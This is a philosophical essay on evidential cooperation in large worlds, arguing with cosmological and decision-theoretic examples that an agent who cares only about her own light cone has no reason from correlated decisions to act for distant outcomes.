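# Whether agents who care only about their own light cone have reason to act for outcomes outside it

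## Light cones, correlated decisions and the question

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory about agents who live too far apart ever to affect one another. Its defenders claim that these agents can still gain by cooperating, because agents who think alike tend to decide alike. When one of them promotes the values of strangers she will never meet, she gets evidence that some of those strangers are promoting hers. Oesterheld introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). It depends on the assumption that people care what happens in places they can never reach, which many would reject on first hearing. If someone does reject it, what reason, if any, does she still have to act for those places? Answering that requires some cosmology, to identify the places, and some decision theory, to explain the basis for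 the claim about strangers.

### What anyone on Earth can reach

An event is a particular place at a particular moment. Its future light cone is the region of space and time that something leaving the event could reach at the speed of light or slower. Nothing travels faster than light, so the event can affect only what is in this region. The event's past light cone is the region from which something could have reached it, so it contains everything that could have affected the event, including everything an observer there could see. Here, "light cone" alone means the future light cone.

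The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what follows under the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the acceleration and large distances eventually double every 12 billion years. Under this model, a signal sent today can only ever reach galaxies within a finite distance, whereas in a static universe it would eventually reach any galaxy.

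A geometric series gives a rough version of the calculation. Suppose a map shows the galaxies at today's distances and stays unchanged as space stretches. Light keeps its real speed, but its speed across the map halves each time real distances double. If distances were already doubling every 12 billion years, light leaving Earth now would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and the total would never pass 17.3 billion. (The exact reach is the integral of c/a(t) from now to the end of time, where a(t) is the scale of space relative to today.) Using the real expansion history, Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon.

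We can see much further than that. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light years on the same map, because light from those regions set out when they were much closer. A sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years fills about 4.5% of one with a radius of 46.4 billion, which fits Ord's statement that people could ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies now in view. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous long-exposure photograph of the distant sky, have already crossed the event horizon. Nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today. What happens beyond the horizon now can never affect Earth, and nothing done on Earth now can affect what lies beyond it.

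The region we can reach also shrinks with time. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to travel from the Local Group (the few dozen galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together) to the nearest neighbouring group.

Two civilisations that cannot reach each other may still be able to reach some of the same galaxies. If they are 20 billion light years apart, both can reach the galaxies halfway between them. Two future light cones that start today have no events in common only if their starting points are more than 33 billion light years apart, which is twice the horizon distance.

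All these figures depend on the acceleration continuing. Ord warns that a model without it would need a new analysis, and *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) contains a similar caution about dark energy that varies over time. If the expansion kept slowing forever, as it would in a universe containing only ordinary matter, the series above would grow without limit and no galaxy would stay out of reach forever.

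### Who else is out there

Ord reports that cosmologists generally believe the pattern of galaxies continues much the same outside all of these spheres. According to *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, the whole universe is much bigger than the visible part unless it is a "small universe", in which everything that exists is already in view. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, Chi and Aldred (2024) give three possibilities, each sufficient on its own for the world to hold a vast number of agents (AGIs are artificial general intelligences). Space may go on forever, in which case they expect infinitely many civilisations. Under eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, our universe is one bubble among many. On the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is an enormous and growing number of parallel branches, some very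 like this one.

Some of these versions are more secure than others. Ellis and Uzan (2016), in *Causal structures in inflation*, stress that the limits on what anyone can observe greatly restrict tests of multiverse claims. The plain spatial version assumes the least, only more of the same beyond the horizon, but Chi and Aldred admit that estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary widely, and that a finite universe might hold too few agents. As a fallback, they argue for betting on a crowded world. If an agent's choice is correlated with many others only in such a world, her choice matters most there, so she should give that world extra weight in deciding. Many people in other Everett branches would be near-copies of people here and would want much the same things, which leaves less to gain by cooperating with them.

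### A prisoner's dilemma with a copy

The decision theory starts from a game that Chi and Aldred describe. Ann and an exact copy of her sit in separate rooms. Each can press "defect", which pays her $1, or "cooperate", which pays the other player $2. Neither sees the other's choice before making her own, they will never meet again, and each cares only about her own money.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
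|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | Ann $2, copy $2 | Ann $0, copy $3 |
| **Ann defects** | Ann $3, copy $0 | Ann $1, copy $1 |

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge each option by what it would cause. Ann's choice of button doesn't affect her copy's, so she should use the same probability p that her copy cooperates when valuing either option. Defecting is then worth 1 + 2p dollars and cooperating is worth 2p. Defecting is worth a dollar more whatever p is, so on this theory Ann should defect. Her copy reasons the same way, and they leave with $1 each.

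On evidential decision theory, an agent should judge each option by what she would expect to happen given that she takes it. The copy will go through the same reasoning as Ann and reach the same conclusion, so she should expect it to do whatever she does. This means p now differs between the two sums. Cooperating is worth $2 and defecting is worth $1, so Ann should cooperate.

Defenders of the causal view are unmoved by the fact that cooperating pairs go home richer. Each cooperator, they point out, was lucky in her opponent and would have had $3 by defecting. The evidential reply is that no exact copy of Ann ever gets the $3, so there is little point in regretting it. Philosophers have not settled this, and Chi and Aldred do not try to: they assume that cooperating with a copy is rational and ask what follows. Everything in ECL is conditional on that assumption, or on one of the other theories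 that agree with it about copies. (Functional decision theory, on which the agent asks what would follow if her whole decision procedure gave one answer or another, is the best known.)

Because exact copies are rare, Chi and Aldred weaken the likeness step by step, from a copy wearing different shoes, through an identical twin and a randomly chosen human, to a randomly chosen intelligent being of any kind. They use *acausal influence* to mean whatever makes the other player more likely to cooperate when Ann does, and they expect it to decrease along this list. On the evidential view, its size is q − r, where q is the chance that the other player cooperates given that Ann does, and r is the chance given that Ann defects. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2r, so Ann should cooperate when q − r is more than one half. The influence is specific to the decision, so two players could match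 closely on puzzles like this one but not at all on what to have for lunch.

An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before she made her observations. Suppose a coin toss gives either Ann or her copy a button that costs its owner $1 and pays the other $10. Ann wins the toss. Her copy has no button, so Ann's choice is not evidence about what her copy will do, and even an evidential reasoner who cares only about her own money would keep her dollar. Before the toss, though, the policy "press the button if you get it" offered an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $10, worth $4.50 on average, so an updateless agent presses. Oesterheld argues for building updatelessness into one's way of deciding, but this is demanding, because the agent pays for a benefit that she already knows goes to someone else.

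### From one copy to a large world

The copy in the next room is a simplified thought experiment. To extend the argument to distant civilisations, Oesterheld uses a larger game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike about odd problems, each reply to a letter without consulting one another. As before, each cares only about her own bank account. Answering "C" gives every other participant $2, and answering "D" gives oneself $5. Everyone gets $5 if all answer D and $38 if all answer C.

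Twenty players don't need to be as alike as two for answering C to pay. Answering C costs $5 and, on the evidential view, raises each participant's expected income by $2 times q − r for each of the other nineteen. It pays once q − r exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13, compared with 0.5 in the two-player game. With a million players on the same terms, 2.5 in a million would be enough. The size of the universe matters to the argument because a correlation far too weak to act on between two people could be decisive among very many.

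The case for ECL, as Oesterheld and then Chi and Aldred present it, runs like this:

1. The world contains a great many agents beyond any given agent's reach, and some of them reason about decisions much as she does.
2. They want different things, and each of them sometimes gets the chance to do a lot for other agents' values at a small cost to her own.
3. If she takes such chances, that is evidence that agents who reason like her take theirs.
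4. Some of what they do then serves her values, in places where she could never have served them herself.
5. So when she expects to gain more this way than she gives up, she should take the chances. If everyone who reasons like this does so, each of them does better by her own lights.

Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it a bit further, for a gain of 1, or use the same effort to found a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. One of those agents may be in the opposite position, in a world already full of interesting things but also full of misery that she could easily relieve, though she doesn't care much about relieving it. If the two reason alike, each does better by her own values when both work toward the other's goals than when both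 pursue their own.

An agent can have reason to help another who cannot help her in return. In a three-agent example from Chi and Aldred, A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. Only C can help A, and A cannot help C. But if all three see their choice as one between keeping and giving, and know that they decide alike, then A's giving is evidence that C gives, so A can expect $7 if she gives and $1 if she keeps.

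The example depends heavily on that shared description. Real options are not labelled "keep" and "give", and an alien's options may look nothing like a human's. Chi and Aldred answer that the agents can share a more abstract decision, whether to commit to cooperating with others who practise ECL. They expect successful reasoners to converge to some degree on how they make such decisions, and they grant that others contest this. This expected convergence looks like the weakest step in the argument, regardless of any questions about values.

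They also illustrate step 5 with made-up numbers. Of a million agents, 10,000 share Ann's values and the other 990,000 want things she is indifferent to. Each agent can defect, making $1 worth of what she herself values, or cooperate, making $3 worth spread evenly over what everybody values. Ann's choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001 if not. If Ann defects, her values gain about $21, of which $1 comes from her and about $20 from like-minded agents who also defect. If she cooperates, her values gain about $30, of which three cents comes from her, about 60 cents from like-minded agents who also cooperate and $29.70 from agents with other values.

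If both probabilities were halved, cooperating would still yield more, about $15 compared with $11, so in a population this large, weak influence is not by itself a reason against cooperating. The choice depends on the relative strength of the two influences. With these payoffs, cooperating stops being worthwhile once Ann's influence over agents with other values falls below about a third of her influence over agents who share hers.

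### The assumption about distant outcomes

Other agents' choices produce nearly all of the $30 and nearly all of the $21. In Hofstadter's game that makes no difference, because the player receives the money no matter who sent it. But nothing reaches the suffering reducer from beyond the event horizon. Her counterpart's kindness reduces suffering somewhere she will never see, and she gains from that only if she cares about suffering there.

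Oesterheld writes that agents in a large world resemble the players of the donation game *if* they care about each other's decisions in distant parts of it. He adds that we cannot benefit agents who do not care about our part of the world. So distant cooperators cannot benefit a person who cares only about her own surroundings.

After Chi Nguyen and Aldred published their introduction in February 2024, a reader commented that the two seemed to assume people care about events outside their light cone in roughly the way they care about events in the near future. The reader added that much of the scepticism about ECL probably came from people who don't. Nguyen agreed that they had assumed this, and said ECL would matter less to the decisions of someone who cares little or not at all about what lies outside their light cone.

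She allowed for two possible exceptions. The first was that if this world is a simulation running on a computer in another universe, someone outside it may be able to intervene in it. The second was cooperation with a future AI on Earth, which would share our light cone whatever it cared about. Her best guess was that neither should move such a person very much, but she said that this was not her focus and that she had not properly thought through ECL for people with indexical values. Those are values whose object depends on who "I" am, or where "here" and "now" are, so two exact copies who hold them want different things. Ann and her copy have values of this kind, since each wants the money in her own account and is indifferent to the other's.

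## What it means to care only about one's own light cone

Someone who says "I care only about what happens in my own light cone" could hold any of several sets of values, and the differences between them matter once we consider distant agents.

### What the sentence can express

She might care about her light cone because it is hers. If she had lived in a far-off galaxy, she would have cared about the region within reach of that galaxy instead. These values are indexical, like Ann's wish for money in her own account. (If her world were a simulation, she would also have to say whether "her" light cone was the one she seems to live in or that of the computer running it.)

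Or she might care about this particular region of space and time, the way a patriot cares about a country. The patriot still wants the country to do well after moving abroad, and a foreigner who has never been there can want the same. A being beyond the event horizon could share her concern for the region around the Milky Way, though it could do nothing to help it.

Her concern might instead fade with distance. (This usually means distance in space, but Oesterheld points out that distance in time and social distance play similar roles in ethical judgment.) How much of her concern then lies outside her reach depends heavily on how fast it fades. If every cubic light year holds the same amount of value and her concern for a place halves with each billion light years of distance, less than a tenth of one percent of her total concern falls on places beyond the event horizon, 16.5 billion light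 years away. If her concern halves only every five billion light years, about 60% does, because there is so much more space at large distances. So she can care more about each nearby place than about any distant one and still have most of her concern outside her reach.

A selfish person cares about her own life, which takes place inside her light cone, but the light cone is not why she cares. Oesterheld expects that some agents care almost exclusively about their own part of the multiverse, and he suggests two reasons, egoism and "absurdity heuristics" (the habit of dismissing ideas because they sound absurd). Someone who seems indifferent to the people in other Everett branches may simply not believe they exist, rather than lack concern for them. Oesterheld is unsure that belief and preference differ in practice when the belief makes no testable prediction, but one can at least ask what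 she would want if she became convinced that those people exist.

Most people probably have a mixture of concerns. The same person can be selfish about her career, attached to a particular valley, and sorry about suffering wherever it occurs. How much distant outcomes count for her depends on how she weighs that last concern against the others.

Some values look local but restrict concern by kind rather than by location. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who live in another universe, could not exist under our physics, and care only about fellow Namuhs. Nothing that happens here matters to them, but they would care about a colony of Namuhs in any light cone, so their concern has no limit in space.

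### Universe-wide values

Lukas Finnveden, who has written about what ECL would imply in practice, uses the term *universe-wide values* for the opposite case. A person has such values if, were she able to have a large enough impact outside the light cone, the value of her different actions "would be dominated by the impact that those actions had outside our lightcone".

The definition is conditional, so she can meet it without believing that she has any such impact. She can also care about distant places without meeting it. Let L be the good an action does inside the light cone and D the good it does outside, and suppose she values the action at L + wD. If her values are purely local, w is zero. If w is 1/1000 and D has no upper limit, her values are universe-wide, because a large enough D outweighs any L. But suppose she caps wD at the value of one life saved nearby. She still cares about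 distant places, but no distant impact will dominate her choice when more than one local life is at stake, so her values are neither purely local nor universe-wide.

Oesterheld also writes about "universalist" values, which a great many agents across the universe hold, whether or not those values are universe-wide. A dislike of suffering could be both universalist and universe-wide. A wish that every galaxy should contain string quartets is universe-wide but presumably rare. Concern for one's own offspring may be very common among evolved beings, but it need not extend beyond those offspring.

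### The same sentence from two speakers

Suppose Ann is on Earth and an exact copy of her is 40 billion light years away, so that their light cones have no events in common. Each says, "I care only about my light cone." A benefactor who can act anywhere asks each of them separately where to place a single benefit.

| What the sentence expresses | Ann chooses | Her copy chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the speaker's light cone, whichever it is | Ann's light cone | The copy's light cone |
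| Concern for one fixed region, in fact Ann's | Ann's light cone | Ann's light cone |
| Concern that fades with distance from the speaker | Close to Ann | Close to the copy |
| Selfishness | Ann herself | The copy herself |

If they had impartial universe-wide values instead, both would name whichever place could use the benefit best.

The puzzle is how two people who are exactly alike, down to the words they use, can want different things. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) gives the classic treatment of the same puzzle about belief. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe something he would put as "*I* am making a mess".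 No other description of him explains his stopping. If he had seen himself in a mirror and thought "*he* is making a mess", he would have sped up to catch the man he saw. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I".

Perry concludes that we have to distinguish the state a believer is in from what she believes by being in it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and all of them will check their carts, but each believes that a different person, herself, is making a mess. On the indexical reading, the same distinction applies to the desires of Ann and her copy. They are in the same state, but they want the benefit in different places.

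What someone believes can also stay the same while their state changes. In another of Perry's examples, a professor believes of noon that his meeting starts then. Beforehand he thinks "the meeting will begin" and should prepare, at noon he thinks "it is beginning" and should go, and later he thinks "it has begun" and should apologise. In the same way, someone in Ann's region and a distant well-wisher can share a fixed-region concern. The first thinks of the region as "here" and works to improve it, while the second thinks of it as "there" and can only hope it goes well there.

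Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, applies the point to desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. They think their world very good and want exactly that world, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an additional desire. He already wants the world to be exactly as it is, so this desire cannot be about how the world as a whole should go. Lewis takes it to be a desire to have a certain property oneself.

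In Lewis's terms, Ann and her copy want the same thing, which is to have the property of living in a light cone where things go well, while in Perry's terms they want different things. The two accounts differ only in how they describe these desires. On both, a benefit in Ann's light cone gives Ann what she wants and does nothing for her copy.

If Ann picks out the region in the table's fixed-region row by thinking "this one", her exact copy also thinks "this one" but picks out a different region, so the concern is still indexical. To share a fixed-region concern, they need a way of identifying the region that doesn't depend on who is doing it. Suppose both own a complete atlas of the universe that shows two regions, numbered 1 and 2, where people like them live. Like the gods, they can know everything in the atlas without knowing where they are in it. Both can then want region 1 to flourish,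 and both may call it "my light cone" because they assume they live there, but only Ann is right. Lewis discusses a similar mistake, in which a madman named Heimson and the philosopher David Hume both believe "I am Hume", and only Hume is right.

Telling the copy that she lives in region 2 would reveal which values she holds. If her values are indexical, she will now work for region 2. If they concern a fixed region, she will still want region 1 to go well but will learn that she can do nothing for it.

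What "my light cone" refers to also depends on the time, since Ann's light cone tomorrow will be a smaller region inside the one she has today. Lewis gives an example of an attitude that depends on the time in this way. When he finishes the tedious chore of graduate admissions, he will think "thank goodness that's over", and his relief will be about what time it is now, since he knew the dates all along. If Ann cares about whatever she can reach *now*, she will lose interest in a galaxy once it is out of reach, but if she cares about whatever she can reach from noon today, she will go on caring about it.

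Not everyone accepts Perry's account of action. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) disputes the idea that agents must in general take account of the relation between an indexical and its referent when they act. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he gave the phrase in 1979. The classification above works whichever view is right, because it requires only that two people can sincerely say the same words and then give the benefactor different answers, which seems hard to deny.

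### Final values, instrumental reasons and action-relevance

An agent's *final* values cover what she wants for its own sake. She has an *instrumental* reason to promote something else when doing so serves those values. For example, Oesterheld remarks that people with quite different moral aims all try to acquire money and political influence, because both are useful for almost anything.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on both final and instrumental value. Oesterheld's suffering reducer places no final value on the art and science she promotes, only on the relief of suffering elsewhere. Her reason for promoting them is instrumental in a slightly loose sense, since her work is evidence of that relief and does not cause it. An agent with purely local values has no final value that such a distant benefit could serve. Any reason she has to act for outcomes outside her light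 cone must therefore be instrumental, serving something she values inside it.

A reason in favour of an option may not change what someone should do. Suppose Ann can spend a year restoring a wetland, worth 10 by her values, or building a seed bank, worth 7. She then discovers a further reason to build the seed bank. If it adds 2, the seed bank is worth 9 and she should still restore the wetland. If it adds 4, the seed bank is worth 11 and becomes her best option. A reason is *action-relevant* if it changes which available option is best, as the reason worth 4 does. Even a very large consideration may not be action-relevant. If one added 50 to both options, Ann should still restore the wetland.

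Oesterheld similarly holds that agents who cooperate at a distance should attend only to the preferences that guide one another's choices, whether or not anyone would call those preferences moral. One of his examples of a preference that may not guide choice is that readers can care deeply how a story ends without trying to lobby or coerce its author. Some people's good wishes for distant civilisations may be like this. If a woman says she hopes that beings beyond the horizon are flourishing, but would not give up an afternoon for them under any circumstances, then her values are local for the purpose of deciding what to do.

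### Whether distance is a morally arbitrary limit

Lukas Gloor argues against local values in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of Oesterheld's proposal on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). ("MSR" is multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for ECL.) Gloor notes that many ethical theories, including most versions of consequentialism, treat geographical distance as irrelevant to moral value. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers wherever and whenever it happens. He thinks this should hold even for worlds so far away that no information from them can ever reach us.

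The edge of a light cone is an especially odd place to stop caring. If Ann cares only about what she can reach now, the inhabitants of a galaxy stop mattering to her on the day it passes out of reach, although nothing has changed for them. She can avoid this by fixing a date and counting everything that was within reach then, but her choice of date would be arbitrary.

Defenders of local values can answer that they are reporting what they want, not claiming that it is good. Lewis gives them some support by comparing a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere nice, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. Lewis expects the comparison to improve our view of the snob more than it damages our view of the crusader. Wants about one's own location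 are therefore ordinary in form, and it isn't confused to have them.

How far this answer succeeds depends on why the person cares about anything nearby. A selfish woman can accept everything Gloor says and carry on as before. It is harder for someone who wants to relieve suffering in her own light cone *because* it is bad for those who suffer. Her own ground for caring applies equally beyond the horizon, and she needs some further reason to stop there. (Whether indexical values would survive such reflection is a separate matter from whether people hold them now.)

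The usual reasons for favouring people nearby don't seem to justify caring only about one's own light cone. We may owe more to kin, to people who share our way of life, or to people who are worse off than others. Distance is often a fair guide to these things on Earth, but it is a bad guide on the largest scale, since the people in a nearly identical Everett branch resemble Ann's neighbours far more closely than people on another continent do. Ann also cannot send help past the horizon, but that limits her options without settling what she would want for the people there.

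People's behaviour gives local values more support, though only limited support. Oesterheld finds the philosophical debate about distance inconclusive and thinks behaviour is clearer evidence. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, yet they give only modest sums to charity and tend to prefer local causes, even where the same money would achieve more in a poor country. He concludes that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near.

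Psychologists partly explain this with *construal level theory*, which Oesterheld reviews. In this theory, people think concretely about nearby things and abstractly about distant ones, whether the distance is in space, time, social relation or likelihood. This can change what they favour as well as how strongly they favour it. Oesterheld expects, for instance, that many people who support legal cannabis would be uneasy if their own daughter began smoking it regularly. If the gap between near and far values is a bias that careful thought would remove, it isn't obvious which side needs correcting. In some experiments, people thinking abstractly gave more weight to their values and less to passing social pressure, but other studies link abstract thinking to overconfidence. Oesterheld declines to call either way of thinking morally superior in general.

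None of this evidence shows concern falling to zero at a boundary. People would also give less to distant strangers if their concern faded with distance, or if they combined local concern with a modest concern for the whole universe. Oesterheld also admits that there is little research on how people care about alien civilisations, so conclusions about them rest on studies of much shorter distances. The evidence that some people care nothing about unreachable places is mostly what they say in conversation and in comments like the one Nguyen answered. There is no reason to doubt their word, though few of them can ever have faced a choice that tested it.

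### Infinite totals

A more technical argument for limiting one's concern starts from the possibility that the universe is infinite. Suppose value adds up, every place counts equally, and there are already infinitely many happy lives. The total is infinite whether or not Ann saves one more person, so by that measure all her options are equally good. This problem is called *infinitarian paralysis*, and the CLR summary concedes that it may be a strong argument against multiverse-wide cooperation. Gloor replies that it would be just as strong against every form of consequentialism that adds up value. He says he is basically hoping that someone will find a solution.

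Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend a partial solution they call Sum of Differences. This principle compares two outcomes by subtracting the second's value from the first's at each place and adding up the differences. In one of their examples, there are infinitely many places. The first outcome has value 0 at the first place and 1 everywhere else. The second has value 1 at the first place, 0 at the next two, and 1 at all the rest. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, +1, +1 and then all zeros. They add up to +1, so the first outcome is better. Almost every proposal for extending additive, impartial theories to infinite worlds agrees with this principle.

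It follows that an agent who can affect only a finite region may reason as if nothing else existed, because the infinite remainder is the same whatever she does, like the 50 added to both of Ann's projects. *On infinite ethics* notes that the speed of light and entropy probably make her causal influence finite. So for anyone who thinks only causal effects matter in choosing, infinite totals are no reason to stop caring about distant places.

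Defenders of ECL cannot rely on this so easily. *On infinite ethics* treats acausal influence as a second way someone might influence infinitely many places. In an infinite universe, Ann's choice to cooperate could be evidence about infinitely many other agents. Her values lose when agents who share them cooperate, since those agents now put part of their effort into other people's goals, and gain when agents with different values cooperate. She therefore has infinitely many losses and infinitely many gains to add up, and the running total can rise or fall without limit depending on the order in which she adds them. Sum of Differences applies only when the order makes no difference, so it does not rank her options.

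Cooperation could still be the better choice if Ann used another rule, such as comparing average gains over larger and larger regions. But Tarsney and Wilkinson report that all existing proposals for infinite worlds have significant counterintuitive implications, and that impossibility results rule out a view without them. They add that substantial problems remain unsolved for cases in which an action has infinite predictable effects. The worry about infinity is therefore much more serious for ECL than for ordinary impartial ethics, and Gloor understates this difference by replying that everyone has the same problem.

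It is still a weak reason for adopting local values. Someone who cannot use her values to rank her options has learned that they are hard to act on, but she may still hold them. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention giving up impartiality as one way out, but they judge the drawbacks of keeping it to be bearable. Limiting concern to one's light cone also wouldn't guarantee a finite total. They point out that on some versions of the standard cosmological model, the universe lasts for ever and chance fluctuations can keep producing life. Since a future light cone has no end in time, a single one could then contain infinitely many lives. Discounting distant times steadily enough would keep the total finite, so if infinity is a reason to narrow one's concern, it is a reason to care less about more distant times rather than to stop caring at the edge of the light cone.

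## Why purely local values remove the usual case for cooperating at a distance

### What has to hold for cooperation to pay

Oesterheld works out when cooperation pays in an idealised case. There are n agents whose decisions match perfectly, so either all of them cooperate or none does. Each can produce b_u units of value for herself, or b_other units for each of k agents drawn at random from the n. If they all help themselves, each ends up with b_u. If they all help others, they hand out n × k gifts between them, and any given agent can expect k of those, worth k × b_other to her. She should therefore cooperate exactly when

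k × b_other > b_u.

An agent who could make 10 units for herself or 4 units for each of three others should help the others, because 12 is more than 10. Neither the size of the population nor the number of other agents who would defect regardless of her choice affects this comparison.

Oesterheld admits that the set-up is unrealistic. Its most obviously unrealistic assumption is perfect matching, but it also assumes that all n agents "have values that can benefit from behavior in other universes to the same extent". For an agent with local values, that extent is zero, because distant agents can produce nothing she values, however generous they are. So b_other is zero when she is the recipient, and k × 0 never exceeds a positive b_u.

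Stronger correlation doesn't help, because a gift worth nothing to its recipient fails at every level of correlation. For two agents who match imperfectly, Oesterheld derives the condition b_other > b_u/(q − r), where q − r is again the size of one agent's acausal influence on the other. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, q − r is 0.6, and a gift must be worth more than five thirds of what the giver gives up. Stronger correlation only lowers that ratio.

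### The part of the sum that disappears

The same result holds for agents with any number of options. Write a_j for what agent j does, and u_ij(a_j) for how good that is by agent i's values. Oesterheld treats it as natural, for agents who never interact, that i's total utility is simply the sum over everyone:

U_i = u_i1(a_1) + u_i2(a_2) + … + u_in(a_n).

On Earth this would often be wrong. For example, whether it is good to drive on the left depends on which side everyone else drives on. It can also be wrong at a distance. One of Oesterheld's examples is a wish for the multiverse to contain at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Another proof helps fulfil that wish only if no one else has found one.

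Suppose Ann is agent i. On the evidential view, the value of her taking option x is

u_ii(x) + the sum, over every other agent j, of the expected value of u_ij(a_j) given that Ann does x.

Correlation affects the value of x only through the second part, because Ann's choice changes what she should expect the others to do. If her values are purely local and nobody else can affect her light cone, u_ij is zero for every j other than i. The second part is then zero, and x is worth u_ii(x) however strongly the others' decisions correlate with hers. (A constant in place of zero would leave the ranking of options unchanged, since it adds the same amount to each.) Causal decision theory assigns x the same value, so for such an agent the dispute between the two theories makes no difference to how she should treat distant strangers.

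Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, divides a player's expected utility in the same way, into what she produces for herself and what all the others produce. He notes that with many players the second part dominates, so a player can ignore what she does for herself in her own universe. This holds for universe-wide values, but a player with purely local values is left with only what she produces for herself.

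His simplified formula doesn't cover Ann's case if her values are indexical. It assumes what he calls anonymity, which means that utilities depend on an agent's type and not on which particular agent she is. A player then values what another player of her type achieves exactly as much as her own achievements. Ann and her distant copy are of the same type, but each gives full weight to her own light cone and none to the other's.

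In Chi and Aldred's example with a million agents, other people's choices supplied about $20 of the $21 that Ann's values gained if she defected, and nearly all of the $30 if she cooperated. If her values are purely local, none of that money counts, so defecting is worth the $1 she makes herself and cooperating is worth three cents.

### One table, two sets of values

Suppose Ann takes the place of the suffering reducer in Oesterheld's example. Her counterpart, Bea, loves art but lives amid misery, so far away that neither can ever affect anything the other can reach. On Oesterheld's figures, each can achieve 1 unit by serving her own values or 100 units by serving the other's.

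| Ann serves | Bea serves | Relief near Ann | Relief near Bea | Worth to Ann, universe-wide values | Worth to Ann, local values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea's values | Ann's values | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Bea's values | Bea's values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's values | Ann's values | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| Ann's values | Bea's values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Ann and Bea are certain to decide alike, either each serves the other's values (the top row) or each serves her own (the bottom row). With universe-wide values, Ann compares 100 with 1 and should cooperate, even if their choices are only loosely correlated, as long as q − r exceeds one hundredth. With local values, she compares 0 with 1 and should keep to her own projects, whatever q and r are. Each row produces the same relief in both cases, and Ann's choice gives her the same evidence about Bea's.

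Bea loses as well. If she knows that Ann's values are local, she should expect Ann to serve those values whatever Bea does, so Bea's kindness is no longer evidence that Ann will be kind in return. Oesterheld lists five conditions that someone must meet to cooperate across the multiverse, including caring about what happens in places where other cooperators may be. Chi and Aldred state the same assumption in a footnote.

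Oesterheld distinguishes this kind of indifference from ignorance. Someone who has never heard of other universes can't set out to help anyone in them, but people there can still produce things she would value, so cooperators can have reason to include her even though she will never repay them. If she is instead indifferent to their part of the world, they can't do anything for her there.

### A chain with a local agent in it

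One might hope that the benefit would come back to Ann indirectly, as in Chi and Aldred's three-agent example. There, A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, but if they decide alike, all three do better by giving.

If the three instead live in light cones that don't overlap, no money can cross between them, so a "gift" has to be something the giver produces in her own light cone because the recipient values it. A can still do this for B even if A's own values are purely local, provided that B cares about what happens where A lives. But the $7 that C would produce for A appears where C lives, and A values nothing there, so giving is worth nothing to A, while keeping is worth $1. Oesterheld's point that cooperation needs no reciprocity means that A's benefit doesn't have to come from B, but it still has to come from someone, and nobody outside A's light cone can provide it.

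C then keeps $2, because A was the only agent it could have benefited. B would have gained $4 from A, but B can see that A has no reason to give, so B keeps $1. If A's values had been wider, A would have ended up with $7, B with $4 and C with $5.

A similar collapse occurs in a game that Oesterheld calls the donation ladder. Each person on a long list can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down. Nobody can give to the first person. If the players don't know their positions, each should give, because she probably has someone above her who will decide as she does. If they do know, the first should keep her money. The second then can't expect a gift, so she should keep hers too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone below. Someone with purely local values is always in the first person's position, wherever she lives. In a chain of three, A spoils cooperation for everyone else, but in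 a large population the others can leave such a person out and cooperate among themselves.

Oesterheld notes that updateless players would keep giving even after learning their positions, because giving was the best policy before they learned them. That could help Ann only if, from some earlier standpoint, she might have turned out to be someone others could repay.

Cooperation could work even if she cared about only some of what happens outside her light cone. Oesterheld imagines a man called Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and thinks that no computation can produce it. Luca believes some universes consist entirely of computation. He doesn't care what happens in them, so their inhabitants can't do anything there that he would value. Oesterheld argues that Luca should still serve their values when he gives up little by doing so, because agents in other universes, which do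 contain consciousness, are then more likely to serve his. This reason would disappear if Luca cared only about his own universe.

### The four premises

The case against cooperating rests on four premises about the agent and her surroundings:

1. Her values are purely local.
2. She knows which light cone is her own.
3. Nobody outside that light cone can affect what happens in it.
4. Nobody inside it wants anything beyond it.

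If an agent cares only about her own light cone, and what distant agents do makes no difference to anything she values, then evidence that they will behave well is worth nothing to her. If nobody nearby will reward her for producing such evidence either, she has no reason to act for outcomes outside her light cone.

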